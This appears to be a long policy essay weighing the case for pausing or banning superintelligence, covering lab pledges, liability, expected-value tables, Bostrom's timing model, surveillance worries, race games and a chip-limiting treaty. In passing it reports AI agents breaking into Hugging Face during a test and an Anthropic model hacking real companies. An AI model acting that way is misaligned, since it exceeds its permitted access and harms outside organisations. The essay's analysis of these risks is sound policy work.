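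In February 2026, TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Kaplan told the magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while competitors continued. The company's newer policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. It told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's report as showing that Anthropic already has. Cotra works at METR but did not work on that report.

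OpenAI did slow down for a while after the Hugging Face incident. It locked away the model responsible and delayed some of its most advanced training runs. On 26 August it was still pausing some work and holding back Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It released Astra eight days later. Sanders's office claims that none of the three companies has taken "meaningful steps" to honour its promise. That is unfair to OpenAI if its new safeguards were adequate, but the promise left OpenAI to judge the safeguards for itself while its rivals were releasing new models.

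In August 2025, PauseAI's British branch published an open letter in which 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments, which required companies to be open about their testing. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its first safety report on the model until weeks later. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. The dispute was about reporting, so it is weak evidence about whether DeepMind would stop building a dangerous system. But it does show that nobody has the authority to decide who is right when a company and its critics disagree about a voluntary promise.

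The newest commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also creates no legal duties, though Donald Trump called it morally binding. He signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino, it calls for companies to have internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee all three. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

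Such commitments can still have an effect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's and publish its conclusions, which few companies in any industry would allow. But an outside evaluator can only warn the public that a company has gone too far, not make the company stop.

Competition is probably a bigger obstacle than bad faith. Suppose two companies would each prefer that both stopped, but would rather continue than stop alone. Even if both are sincere, neither will stop without some assurance that the other will too. The heads of several labs have described their position this way, offering to slow down if others do. A law could provide that assurance. This is a good reply to people who think the companies' stated willingness makes a law unnecessary, but it also suggests that a binding agreement among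 a handful of companies might achieve some of the same result.

### Punishing harm after it happens

Most dangerous activities are legal, and the law makes people pay if they hurt someone. Schlangen draws on this tradition in Reason when he objects that the American bill bans systems for what they could do instead of the harm they have done. Under liability, a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, and it usually knows more about its own product than a regulator does. Lawmakers also don't have to guess in advance which systems will turn out to be dangerous.

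The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability gives too little deterrence when an injurer could not afford to pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. An AI company worth a trillion dollars could not compensate the victims of a disaster that killed a billion people, and after human extinction there would be nobody to sue it. Even small incidents can go unpunished. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reports that the affected organisations had not detected the activity, and Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models had attacked it. These victims could identify the company responsible only because it came forward.

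The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial remedy. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk. The Hugging Face break-in would be an obvious candidate. Companies would then pay for near misses, since a catastrophe might leave no one to collect damages. But the proposal depends on near misses happening before the catastrophe, and on courts estimating a risk that experts can't agree about. It might also discourage companies from disclosing incidents.

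Another weakness of the fifth premise is that harm may come in stages, and lawmakers could respond to an early accident before a fatal one. The bills of September 2026 are arguably an example. Supporters can answer that legislation is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until more than five years later. If AI is now speeding up AI research, the time between a useful warning and a disaster may be much shorter than that. This is a strong reason to pass a law early, but its restrictions need not all begin at once. Parliament could pass an act now that would take effect when a government evaluator found that a model had a specified ability, if someone could define that ability well enough.

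### Precaution and irreversible loss

All five premises are uncertain, so supporters often appeal to the precautionary principle. Its best-known statement is in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which holds that where there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The declaration doesn't specify how likely the damage must be. Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that stronger versions of the principle contradict themselves, because nearly every option, including a ban, carries some risk of serious harm.

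An expected-value calculation makes the missing assumption visible. Suppose that superintelligence would bring benefits worth 100 units if it went well and a loss of 10,000 units if it went badly. If *p* is the probability that it goes badly, then

value of building now = 100 × (1 − *p*) − 10,000 × *p* = 100 − 10,100 × *p*

Never building it is worth zero, so building is the worse choice whenever *p* is above 100/10,100, or about 1%. If companies build it after a pause that halves the risk but loses 10 units in delayed benefits, the value is 90 − 5,050 × *p*.

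| Assumed risk (*p*) | Build now | Pause, then build | Never build | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 85 | 0 | Build now |
| 1% | −1 | 40 | 0 | Pause |
| 5% | −405 | −163 | 0 | Never build |

The three rows differ only in the probability, but each leads to a different policy. At a risk of 0.1%, the pause does more harm than good. At 5%, halving the risk isn't nearly enough, and a pause would be justified only if it brought the remaining risk below about 0.9%. People who disagree about the law may therefore share the same values and logic but start from different estimates of the probability, which no experiment has measured.

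The result also depends on the size of the loss. If the loss were 1,000 units instead of 10,000, building would be the worse choice only above a risk of about 9%. If the loss were infinite, any risk above zero would justify a ban, but the same reasoning would also rule out many other things, perhaps including the ban itself if it carried a tiny risk of catastrophe. A campaigner who says that "even a small chance is too much" has to explain how small a chance they mean and why it is too much.

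The table leaves out irreversibility, which strengthens the case for a limit. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that keeping options open has a value of its own when people expect to learn more. A legislature can repeal a ban if researchers solve the control problem, but it cannot undo an extinction. "Never build" is therefore worth more than zero if "never" means "not until we know more". This advantage shrinks if the ban would be politically hard to lift or would outlaw the research needed to learn more. Waiting also causes irreversible losses, such as the deaths of patients before a cure arrives.

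### What a pause needs and what a permanent ban needs

The five premises support some kinds of limit more strongly than others. The table compares a pause on today's most advanced AI development with a permanent ban on superintelligence.

| Premise | What a pause needs | What a permanent prohibition needs |
|---|---|---|
| Companies will build it soon | The next few generations of models may be dangerous | Companies could build it eventually |
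| Nobody can reliably control it | True now, but researchers could change it | True indefinitely, or no proof of control could be trusted |
| Failure could be catastrophic and irreversible | The risk outweighs the cost of delay | The risk outweighs the benefits for good |
| Companies will not stop by themselves | True while the pause lasts | True for as long as the ban lasts |
| A later law would be too late | Lawmakers must act before the next models | Lawmakers must act before superintelligence |

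The case for a pause depends much more on the short forecasts. If Erdil is right about 2040, stopping today's training runs would give up useful products to prevent a danger still more than a decade away. The case for prohibiting superintelligence itself would still hold, because banning something nobody can yet build gives up little. This is less true of the British and American bills, because they also restrict precursors.

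The argument for a pause also assumes that people will use the time well, a premise missing from the list. In the example, a pause that left the risk unchanged would simply lose 10 units. Supporters of a pause therefore have to explain what safety researchers could learn while companies were not building more capable models. Some would say researchers could learn plenty from existing models, which still do things their developers struggle to explain.

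If nobody can control superintelligence yet, companies should wait until somebody can, as the Future of Life Institute's conditional prohibition would require. A permanent ban, with no test for lifting it, needs the further claim that control is impossible, or that no demonstration of it could be trusted with so much at stake. ControlAI could reply that its draft doesn't rule out superintelligence forever, because Parliament could always repeal the law, and that developers should have to persuade elected representatives, not a panel of officials. That is a reasonable view of who should decide, but it would be more convincing if the draft specified what evidence a future Parliament should ask for.

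The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill fits the argument less well, because it could end before anyone knows how to control the systems the new department would license.

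## Objections from lost benefits, state power and present harms

Many people who take the danger of superintelligence seriously still oppose a ban. They argue that it would delay or prevent new cures, give officials new powers over computing, impose rules that small companies cannot afford to follow, and lead lawmakers to neglect present harms.

### Lost benefits

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, opposed the Sanders–Casar bill on the day its sponsors announced it. The argument its president, Daniel Castro, made in ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026) has three premises:

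1. More capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower prices.
2. A ban on further advances would give up much of this.
3. The worst risks are "speculative", and safety research can go on while development continues.

Castro concludes that Congress should fund safety work and let companies build. Nine months earlier, in ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), he had proposed auditing high-risk systems and monitoring incidents instead of a ban. His weakest point is the contrast between "tangible" benefits and speculative risks, because the tangible benefits come from existing AI, and the benefits of superintelligence are as speculative as its risks.

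The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped to make people worry about AI, has published a stronger version. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts from the 170,000 people who die every day, mostly of conditions that a well-behaved superintelligence might cure. The average person has about 40 years left. If new treatments gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, that would become about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everybody. Launching then raises life expectancy if

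(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, it would fall to 33%.

Waiting might still be better than launching at once, because safety researchers could use the time. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until the remaining risk has fallen to

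(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now (2.5% in the model), *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (0.07%), and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. The table applies the formula to three starting risks.

| Risk if launched today | Best delay if research cuts the risk by 10% a year | Best delay if research cuts it by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
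| 5% | None | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| *Risk remaining after the delay* | *19%* | *3%* |

So even after a nine-year wait, people following the formula would accept a 19% chance of extinction. This is partly because the formula uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. That rate gives an average of 40 remaining years, but most people alive are young and will die much later. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75% of the world's population. With that rate and research that cuts the risk by 10% a year, people following the formula should wait until the risk is about 6%, although this threshold would rise slowly as today's population aged.

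The model also puts all the danger at the moment of launch. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He wants companies to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers will learn most from the actual system. This is reasonable if they can contain the system while they study it, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

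In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström makes a more basic objection, that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations, ignores what people actually want, and never mentions asking them. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble. Bostrom states that he deliberately counts only people alive today. Counting future people would completely change the answer, since a delay of a few decades would do them little harm, while extinction would prevent them from ever existing. Bostrom also writes that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, but in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader expected others to quote it as a case for acceleration anyway.

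Delay has one drawback even for people who care mainly about the long term, because a safe superintelligence might prevent other disasters, such as an engineered pandemic. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concluded that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined, and to raise it otherwise.

#### Would narrow and existing AI be enough?

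Supporters of the bills answer more simply that most useful AI would stay legal. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that he was still hoping for medical breakthroughs. Three results from 2026 show how well this answer meets the objection.

Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January that, in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it found 73.8%. Mammogram-reading software is a narrow tool that neither bill targets. In June, Google DeepMind reported that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor had raised maths scores in Sierra Leone by 0.26 standard deviations. A tutor needs a general language model, but school maths probably does not require the most capable one. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, did need a frontier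 model. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof with Claude in November, after narrow systems and earlier general models had failed to produce one. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain proof-checking software, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The supporters' answer therefore works for much of medicine and education but is weak for frontier research. Proving a theorem does not cure anyone, but Castro could fairly say that the largest gains would come from applying the same general ability to biology. Even so, Bostrom notes that new treatments have to go through long clinical trials, so AI just short of human level is unlikely to reduce death rates quickly. And if Schlangen is right that the American bill's list of precursors covers today's best models, the bill's sponsors cannot promise that existing AI would stay legal.

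### Surveillance, speech and state monopoly

To enforce a ban, officials have to know who controls large amounts of computing power and what they do with it. Governments often keep powers they acquire in an emergency and find new uses for them. A government that could forbid a computation might forbid one that embarrassed it. It might also stop private companies from building powerful AI and then build it itself. If such abuse is likely enough, a ban could replace the uncontrolled power it was meant to prevent with uncontrolled state power.

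Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, an online supplement to their book, that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism and that a ban on AI research would not need to be very invasive today. Inspectors could watch the few sites with enough chips and electricity to train a frontier model, without monitoring personal laptops. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends a similar plan against critics who called it a "global panopticon". Under that plan, the United States and China would both know where all the AI chips were.

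People already accept inspections of this kind elsewhere. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the accounts and put seals and cameras on the stores. An American pharmacy that stocks opioids registers with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), counts its stock every two years and keeps records of what comes in and goes out. DEA inspectors normally need the owner's consent or a warrant to enter. ControlAI's draft has a register of customers much like the pharmacy's records, but it doesn't require a warrant to enter business premises. Parliament could add that requirement without weakening enforcement much.

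Drug law is also a warning, because enforcing it has meant searching and imprisoning enormous numbers of individuals, not just regulating pharmacies. A ban on AI training could likewise affect more people as training comes to require less hardware. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a project that takes 30,000 chips today would take about 30 in ten years. Inspectors would then have to look inside ordinary offices, and Bostrom mentions an extreme case in which dangerous models run on consumer hardware and nobody can govern them at all. The comparison with nuclear material therefore fits a five-year ban much better than a fifty-year one.

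#### Is code speech?

American developers could also challenge a ban on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. A panel of judges ruled for him, but the government settled before the full court could rule, so the opinion has no legal force. Other courts adopted its reasoning, as Lawfare explains. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the code did, not what it expressed.

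Courts would probably treat a ban on training the way they treated the DVD order. The government would argue that it was regulating a dangerous activity, regardless of the engineers' ideas. Model weights have an even weaker claim to protection than source code, because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads to learn what the author thinks. A law that restricted research itself would pose a greater danger to free speech. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban work on better AI algorithms, and a scientific paper describing such an algorithm is speech by any ordinary standard.

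New cases may settle some of this. xAI sued Colorado in 2026, arguing that a state law violated the First Amendment by pressuring developers to change how they train their models, according to R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China*. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thinks the most important legal questions in AI are now all about the First Amendment. Mowshowitz replies that code is of course speech, but governments regulate a lot of speech.

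#### A ban with an exception for the army

A state monopoly is the worst of these possibilities. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security would push AI work into the military, which has less openness and democratic oversight, and where a small group could use AI to seize power. ControlAI's draft addresses this by binding the Crown. The American bill, from Sanders and Casar, applies its ban to any "person or entity", according to the sponsors' summary. American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government, so Congress should state whether the ban covers the Pentagon.

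The danger of arbitrary power exists even without a ban. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which Congress had written for other purposes, to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. A specific law that set time limits, required officials to publish their reasons and allowed appeals could restrain them more than the laws they already use, although the British draft would need a better appeals process to do this.

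### Do strict rules protect the largest companies?

Economists have long suspected that companies welcome some of the rules they complain about. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a process now usually called regulatory capture. The argument against AI rules goes like this:

1. Licences, audits and lawyers cost a small company nearly as much as a large one.
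2. The large company can afford them more easily.
3. The large company also has more influence over how officials write the rules.

Strict rules would leave AI to the few companies that already dominate it. Compliance costs of $20 million are 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, but 40% for one that takes in $50 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave critics a reason for suspicion in May 2023, when he asked US senators to create an agency to license the most powerful models.

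This objection is serious for licensing but applies poorly to a prohibition. A ban on superintelligence would stop OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from building what they are raising money to build, while a start-up that makes software for dentists would lose nothing. Industry money has also gone to groups that fight strict rules, such as Leading the Future, which suggests that the companies funding them do not expect to profit from those rules.

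The American pause, however, could protect the companies that had been the most reckless. If existing models stayed on the market, OpenAI could keep selling Astra while the law barred newcomers from training anything close to it, and the current ranking of companies would stay in place. Schlangen's harsh reading of the bill would remove this advantage, because the leading companies would have to withdraw their best models too.

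Regulatory capture becomes a greater risk once the pause ends and companies need federal charters. In *Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about the ban, the host says he cannot get his estimate of the risk of doom below 1%, but he dislikes the idea of an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. He values bottom-up experimentation and thinks patients should have a right to try unapproved medicines. He would accept such a regulator only if nothing better were available. Congress could limit the damage by exempting small developers from paperwork, as California does with its revenue threshold. The ban itself should still apply to them, since a small company could also build something dangerous.

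### Attention to present harms

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, opposed the Sanders–Casar bill within hours, although he had told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) called a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI too broad and complained that the bill "focuses too much on hypothetical future risks" at the expense of current ones.

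Some critics argue that lawmakers, journalists and funders have limited attention, so if more of it goes to talk of extinction, less is left for biased algorithms, deepfakes and surveillance, and people harmed by them today wait longer for help. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two critics from AI ethics, made this case in *Scientific American* in 2023. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds a complaint from the global South that wealthy countries' emphasis on existential risk means "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

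*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) tests each step of one version of the critics' argument, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and it may also have caused the worry about extinction. Even if the talk did attract money to AI, people would not necessarily have paid less attention to bias.

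In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, extinction headlines did not consistently lower ordinary readers' concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read those headlines rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. The increase was smaller in a later experiment (0.12 points) and no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Extinction warnings therefore don't seem to hurt other causes much, but it would be wrong to say that they help.

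No experiment has tested whether talk of extinction distracts institutions from AI's present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves the question open for funding, expertise and regulators' priorities. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. At least a few legislators work on both kinds of risk. Hawley and Blumenthal, who proposed federal testing of advanced AI, also introduced a bill in 2025 to keep AI companions away from children. Researchers could test whether they are typical by counting hearings, staff and grants before and after 2023, when the risk of extinction from AI became a mainstream topic.

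Some critics go further than Marcus and think there is nothing to ban. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* answers ControlAI's Andrea Miotti with "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." But legislatures can, as the UK Parliament did in 2001 when it outlawed human reproductive cloning before anybody had cloned a person. A better objection is that a legislature can't easily write a good definition of something nobody has seen.

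Doubting superintelligence doesn't have to mean opposing intervention, either. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport dismisses it as a fantasy but still wants intervention because he thinks the labs are too committed to the idea to act reasonably. Marcus would accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years. He also praises wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute that amounts to a conditional prohibition. Narrow tools could continue, and companies could build more powerful general systems once they had shown "a capable independent authority" that those systems were under control. Marcus objects mainly to the permanence and breadth of Sanders and Casar's bill, and they could address much of his objection by amending it.

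### A jump after the pause

Another objection to pausing is technical, and it applies even if a pause sacrifices no benefits and nobody abuses it. During a pause on training larger models, chip makers keep making chips and researchers keep finding better algorithms, so a company can use all of this at once when the pause ends. Researchers call the stored-up capacity an overhang, and McAleese lists it among the factors that could make AI more dangerous.

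Suppose better hardware and algorithms together quadruple the effective computing power of the largest possible training run every year. Without a pause, companies would build a model at each step and have a year to discover its faults. After a three-year pause, they could jump straight to a model trained with 64 times as much. Bostrom adds that society would also miss the chance to get used to the weaker models in between.

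Less computing power and algorithmic progress would accumulate during a pause than this example suggests. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, and most of that growth came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer, not from better chips. A company that could not legally use 100,000 extra chips for training would have less reason to buy them, but it might still buy many to serve customers of its existing models, and it could switch those to training overnight. Algorithms would probably also improve more slowly, because researchers test many ideas in large experiments that a pause would forbid.

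A legislature can also avoid the jump by ending the pause gradually. It could raise the permitted amount of training computation fourfold each year and require tests at every step. Society would then get the same sequence of models, only later. The department in the Sanders–Casar bill could do something similar through its charters, if it could resist pressure from companies that had waited for years and wanted to catch up.

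A permanent ban has no planned end, so the jump would come only if a government repealed the law or somebody broke it. Its size would depend on how many chips had accumulated by then, and campaigners disagree about whether to limit data centres. Sanders's separate moratorium would stop new ones. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* opposes a ban on building them in the United States, partly on the grounds that it would not stop superintelligence from being developed. Following ControlAI's advice would preserve more of the benefits of ordinary AI, but anyone who later broke the permanent ban would have far more hardware.

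## Whether one country's limit can work

The race objection is that a national law stops only the companies it can reach, so foreign companies carry on and the country that limited itself loses its lead without making anyone safer. Donald Trump made this argument to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He said "Whoever wins Superintelligence wins" and added that the United States led China "by a lot" and would keep its lead, according to Innocent (2026) in *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*. He also rejected international oversight of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to Roytburg (2026) in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. Trump now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so he was defending the whole industry, not only systems that exceed human ability.

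The objection is strongest if the rival is close behind. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. On that estimate, a longer pause would lose the lead. Trump's claim of a large lead weakens the objection, because a country that is far ahead can stop for longer without being overtaken. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese company short of chips might match today's American models fairly soon but still need much longer to surpass them.

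### A prize or a shared danger

Whether a country should stop alone also depends on what it thinks superintelligence is. Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to build it or stop. If only one builds, it gains a lasting advantage worth 10 units and the other loses 10. If both build, each has an even chance of gaining or losing 10, which averages to zero, but each also loses 2 from the race. The middle column of the table shows these payoffs. The last column adds a 20% chance that superintelligence escapes control, whoever builds it, and both countries lose 100 instead.

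| What the countries do | Payoffs to A and B if the winner controls it | Payoffs to A and B with a 20% risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| A builds, B stops | 10 and −10 | −12 and −28 |
| A stops, B builds | −10 and 10 | −28 and −12 |
| Both build | −2 and −2 | −21.6 and −21.6 |

If the winner controls the AI, A does better by building, whether or not B builds. Building gets A 10 instead of 0 if B stops, and −2 instead of −10 if B builds. The same is true for B, so both build and end up worse off than if both had stopped. Trump's argument fits this column.

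With the shared risk included, winning the race alone is worth −12 to A, so A should stop if it expects B to stop. But if B builds anyway, A faces the danger either way and does slightly better by building too (−21.6 instead of −28). The danger therefore gives each side a reason to keep an agreement if it believes the other is keeping it, but not to stop alone. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, because each side needs only enough confidence that the other is also constrained.

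How much confidence is enough depends on the risk. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe and *s* is the probability that B stops, A does better by stopping when

*s* > 8 × (1 − *p*) / (102 × *p* − 2)

| Risk of catastrophe (*p*) | How sure A must be that B will stop |
|---|---|
| 5% | Even certainty is not enough |
| 10% | 88% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 50% | 8% |

A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% would need very good inspections before it stopped building, while one that puts it at 50% could stop on weak evidence that the other side had. A government that puts the risk below about 9% would build even if it were certain that the other side had stopped. These figures depend on the invented payoffs. If the catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000 units instead of 100, the 9% threshold would fall to about 1%.

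The example also assumes that a second project adds no danger. If each project carried its own separate 20% risk, the chance that at least one went wrong would be 36%, and each country would get about −37 if both built. A should then stop even if B doesn't, which would support a national ban. This version may be true if the main danger is an accident in a particular laboratory. If superintelligence is dangerous because nobody's safety methods work, a second project adds much less danger, and A again needs an agreement.

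### Browne's argument and the belief behind it

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, thinks an agreement should be possible because the danger is shared. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, he argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control and that would strip every state of its sovereignty. He contrasts superintelligence with the first nuclear test, which went ahead after scientists calculated that the explosion was extraordinarily unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, as some of them had feared. Nobody has done a similarly reassuring calculation for superintelligence, and Browne says AI scientists are warning of the opposite.

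Browne's conclusion is hard to dispute if nobody can control the technology. But a government that expects its own companies to control it would see a ban as giving up the technology's benefits. Browne's argument therefore requires leaders in both Washington and Beijing to believe that their own engineers would fail and that the other side thinks so too. Trump doesn't believe this. Roytburg reports that after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on 12 September, Trump dismissed the existential threat as a "hoax" and said the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a high IQ. China's president, Xi Jinping, has spoken more cautiously, but he could want AI to stay under human control and still expect Chinese engineers to keep it there.

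These beliefs could change in response to evidence, such as a serious accident or a failed attempt by a government's own experts to control a model they had considered safe. Campaigners who want a treaty therefore have a reason to share technical evidence with both governments. Doing so may matter more than the number of countries that endorse a ban in principle.

### What a British ban would reach

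Browne wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence at home first and then build a coalition. ControlAI's draft of the UK bill follows the same order. Under clause 38, someone commits an offence only if they carry out a prohibited activity in the United Kingdom, meaning that "a substantial part" of the technical, computing, operational or organisational steps takes place there. The clause would cover an executive in California who directed prohibited work in London, but not a company that did everything in Texas, even if it planned to sell the result to British customers.

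Britain hosts few frontier developers. The main one is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. The draft could stop its London researchers from working on a prohibited project, but Google could move the project to its American offices. The law would be harder to apply to a project split between countries. If researchers in London designed the training method and colleagues ran it on computers in Iowa, a court would have to decide whether the British part was substantial. British users might also reach a superintelligence over the internet even if all its computers were abroad, and the draft doesn't make clear whether anyone would then be operating it in the UK.

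Diplomacy is meant to make up for the draft's limited reach. Under clause 32, the Home Secretary "must seek to secure" a worldwide prohibition, with inspections, provision for other states to join later, and measures to induce reluctant ones to do so. Clause 33 requires at least one international meeting of ministers in each half of the year. Under clause 35, the Home Secretary would report to Parliament on progress every year, and the first report would have to set out the government's negotiating aims.

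These duties could keep the subject on the government's agenda, but a minister could fulfil them without getting any closer to a treaty. A court could check whether the meetings took place, but it could hardly judge whether the minister had made a serious effort to negotiate. The draft assigns them to the Home Secretary, although the Foreign Secretary would normally lead on a treaty. It requires the minister to engage with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, Britain's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, but leaves engagement with China to the minister's discretion.

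Clause 34 is more practical. Within six months of the act becoming law, the Home Secretary would have to prepare plans in case a superintelligence appeared likely anywhere in the world. The plans would cover the armed forces, the police, essential services and communication with the public, and officials would have to rehearse them at least every six months. Britain would benefit from such plans even if no other country followed its example.

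The race objection has little force against the British bill, because Britain has only a small part of the lead to lose. For the same reason, the bill would do little on its own to reduce the danger. It could remove one possible refuge for companies leaving a stricter country, and give other governments a tested legal text to copy. Britain also has some standing as a host. As RUSI's commentary points out, it held the first AI safety summit in 2023 and set up the first government AI safety institute. An American ban would do more to reduce the danger, because it would bind most of the leading companies, but the race objection to it is stronger, because the United States has the largest lead to lose.

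### A treaty built around chips

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have written the most detailed treaty proposal so far. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition through an executive council that other powerful states could join later. Other countries would join the coalition in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, or because they feared sanctions.

The treaty would limit training by total operations (FLOP), with two thresholds. The table shows how long a training run of each size would take on 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, if each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

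| Size of training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed | Up to 18 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Coalition must approve and monitor it | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited | More than 5 years |

No one could keep more than 16 H100s, or chips with equivalent computing power, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Their owner could train small models freely but would need years to exceed the upper limit.

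That limit is strict. It is a tenth of the threshold for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, and Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the limit allows. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones above the limit. The researchers chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

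To enforce the limits, governments would have to find existing chips and track new ones, using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblower tips and spying. Inspectors would initially need constant physical access to the chips to check that owners were running existing models and not training new ones. The coalition would develop tamper-resistant monitoring devices so that it could rely less on inspectors later.

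Even with limits on chips, researchers could find ways to build more capable AI with the same amount of computation, so the treaty would also ban some research on general-purpose AI. It would exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work, few enough for governments to interview them and protect those who report violations.

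If a country refused to join or broke the rules, the coalition would start with export controls and sanctions, and could then disrupt the country's AI projects by other means. This threat is serious for a small country but much less credible against the two founders, which both have nuclear weapons. Keeping them in would depend mainly on each preferring the treaty to a renewed race.

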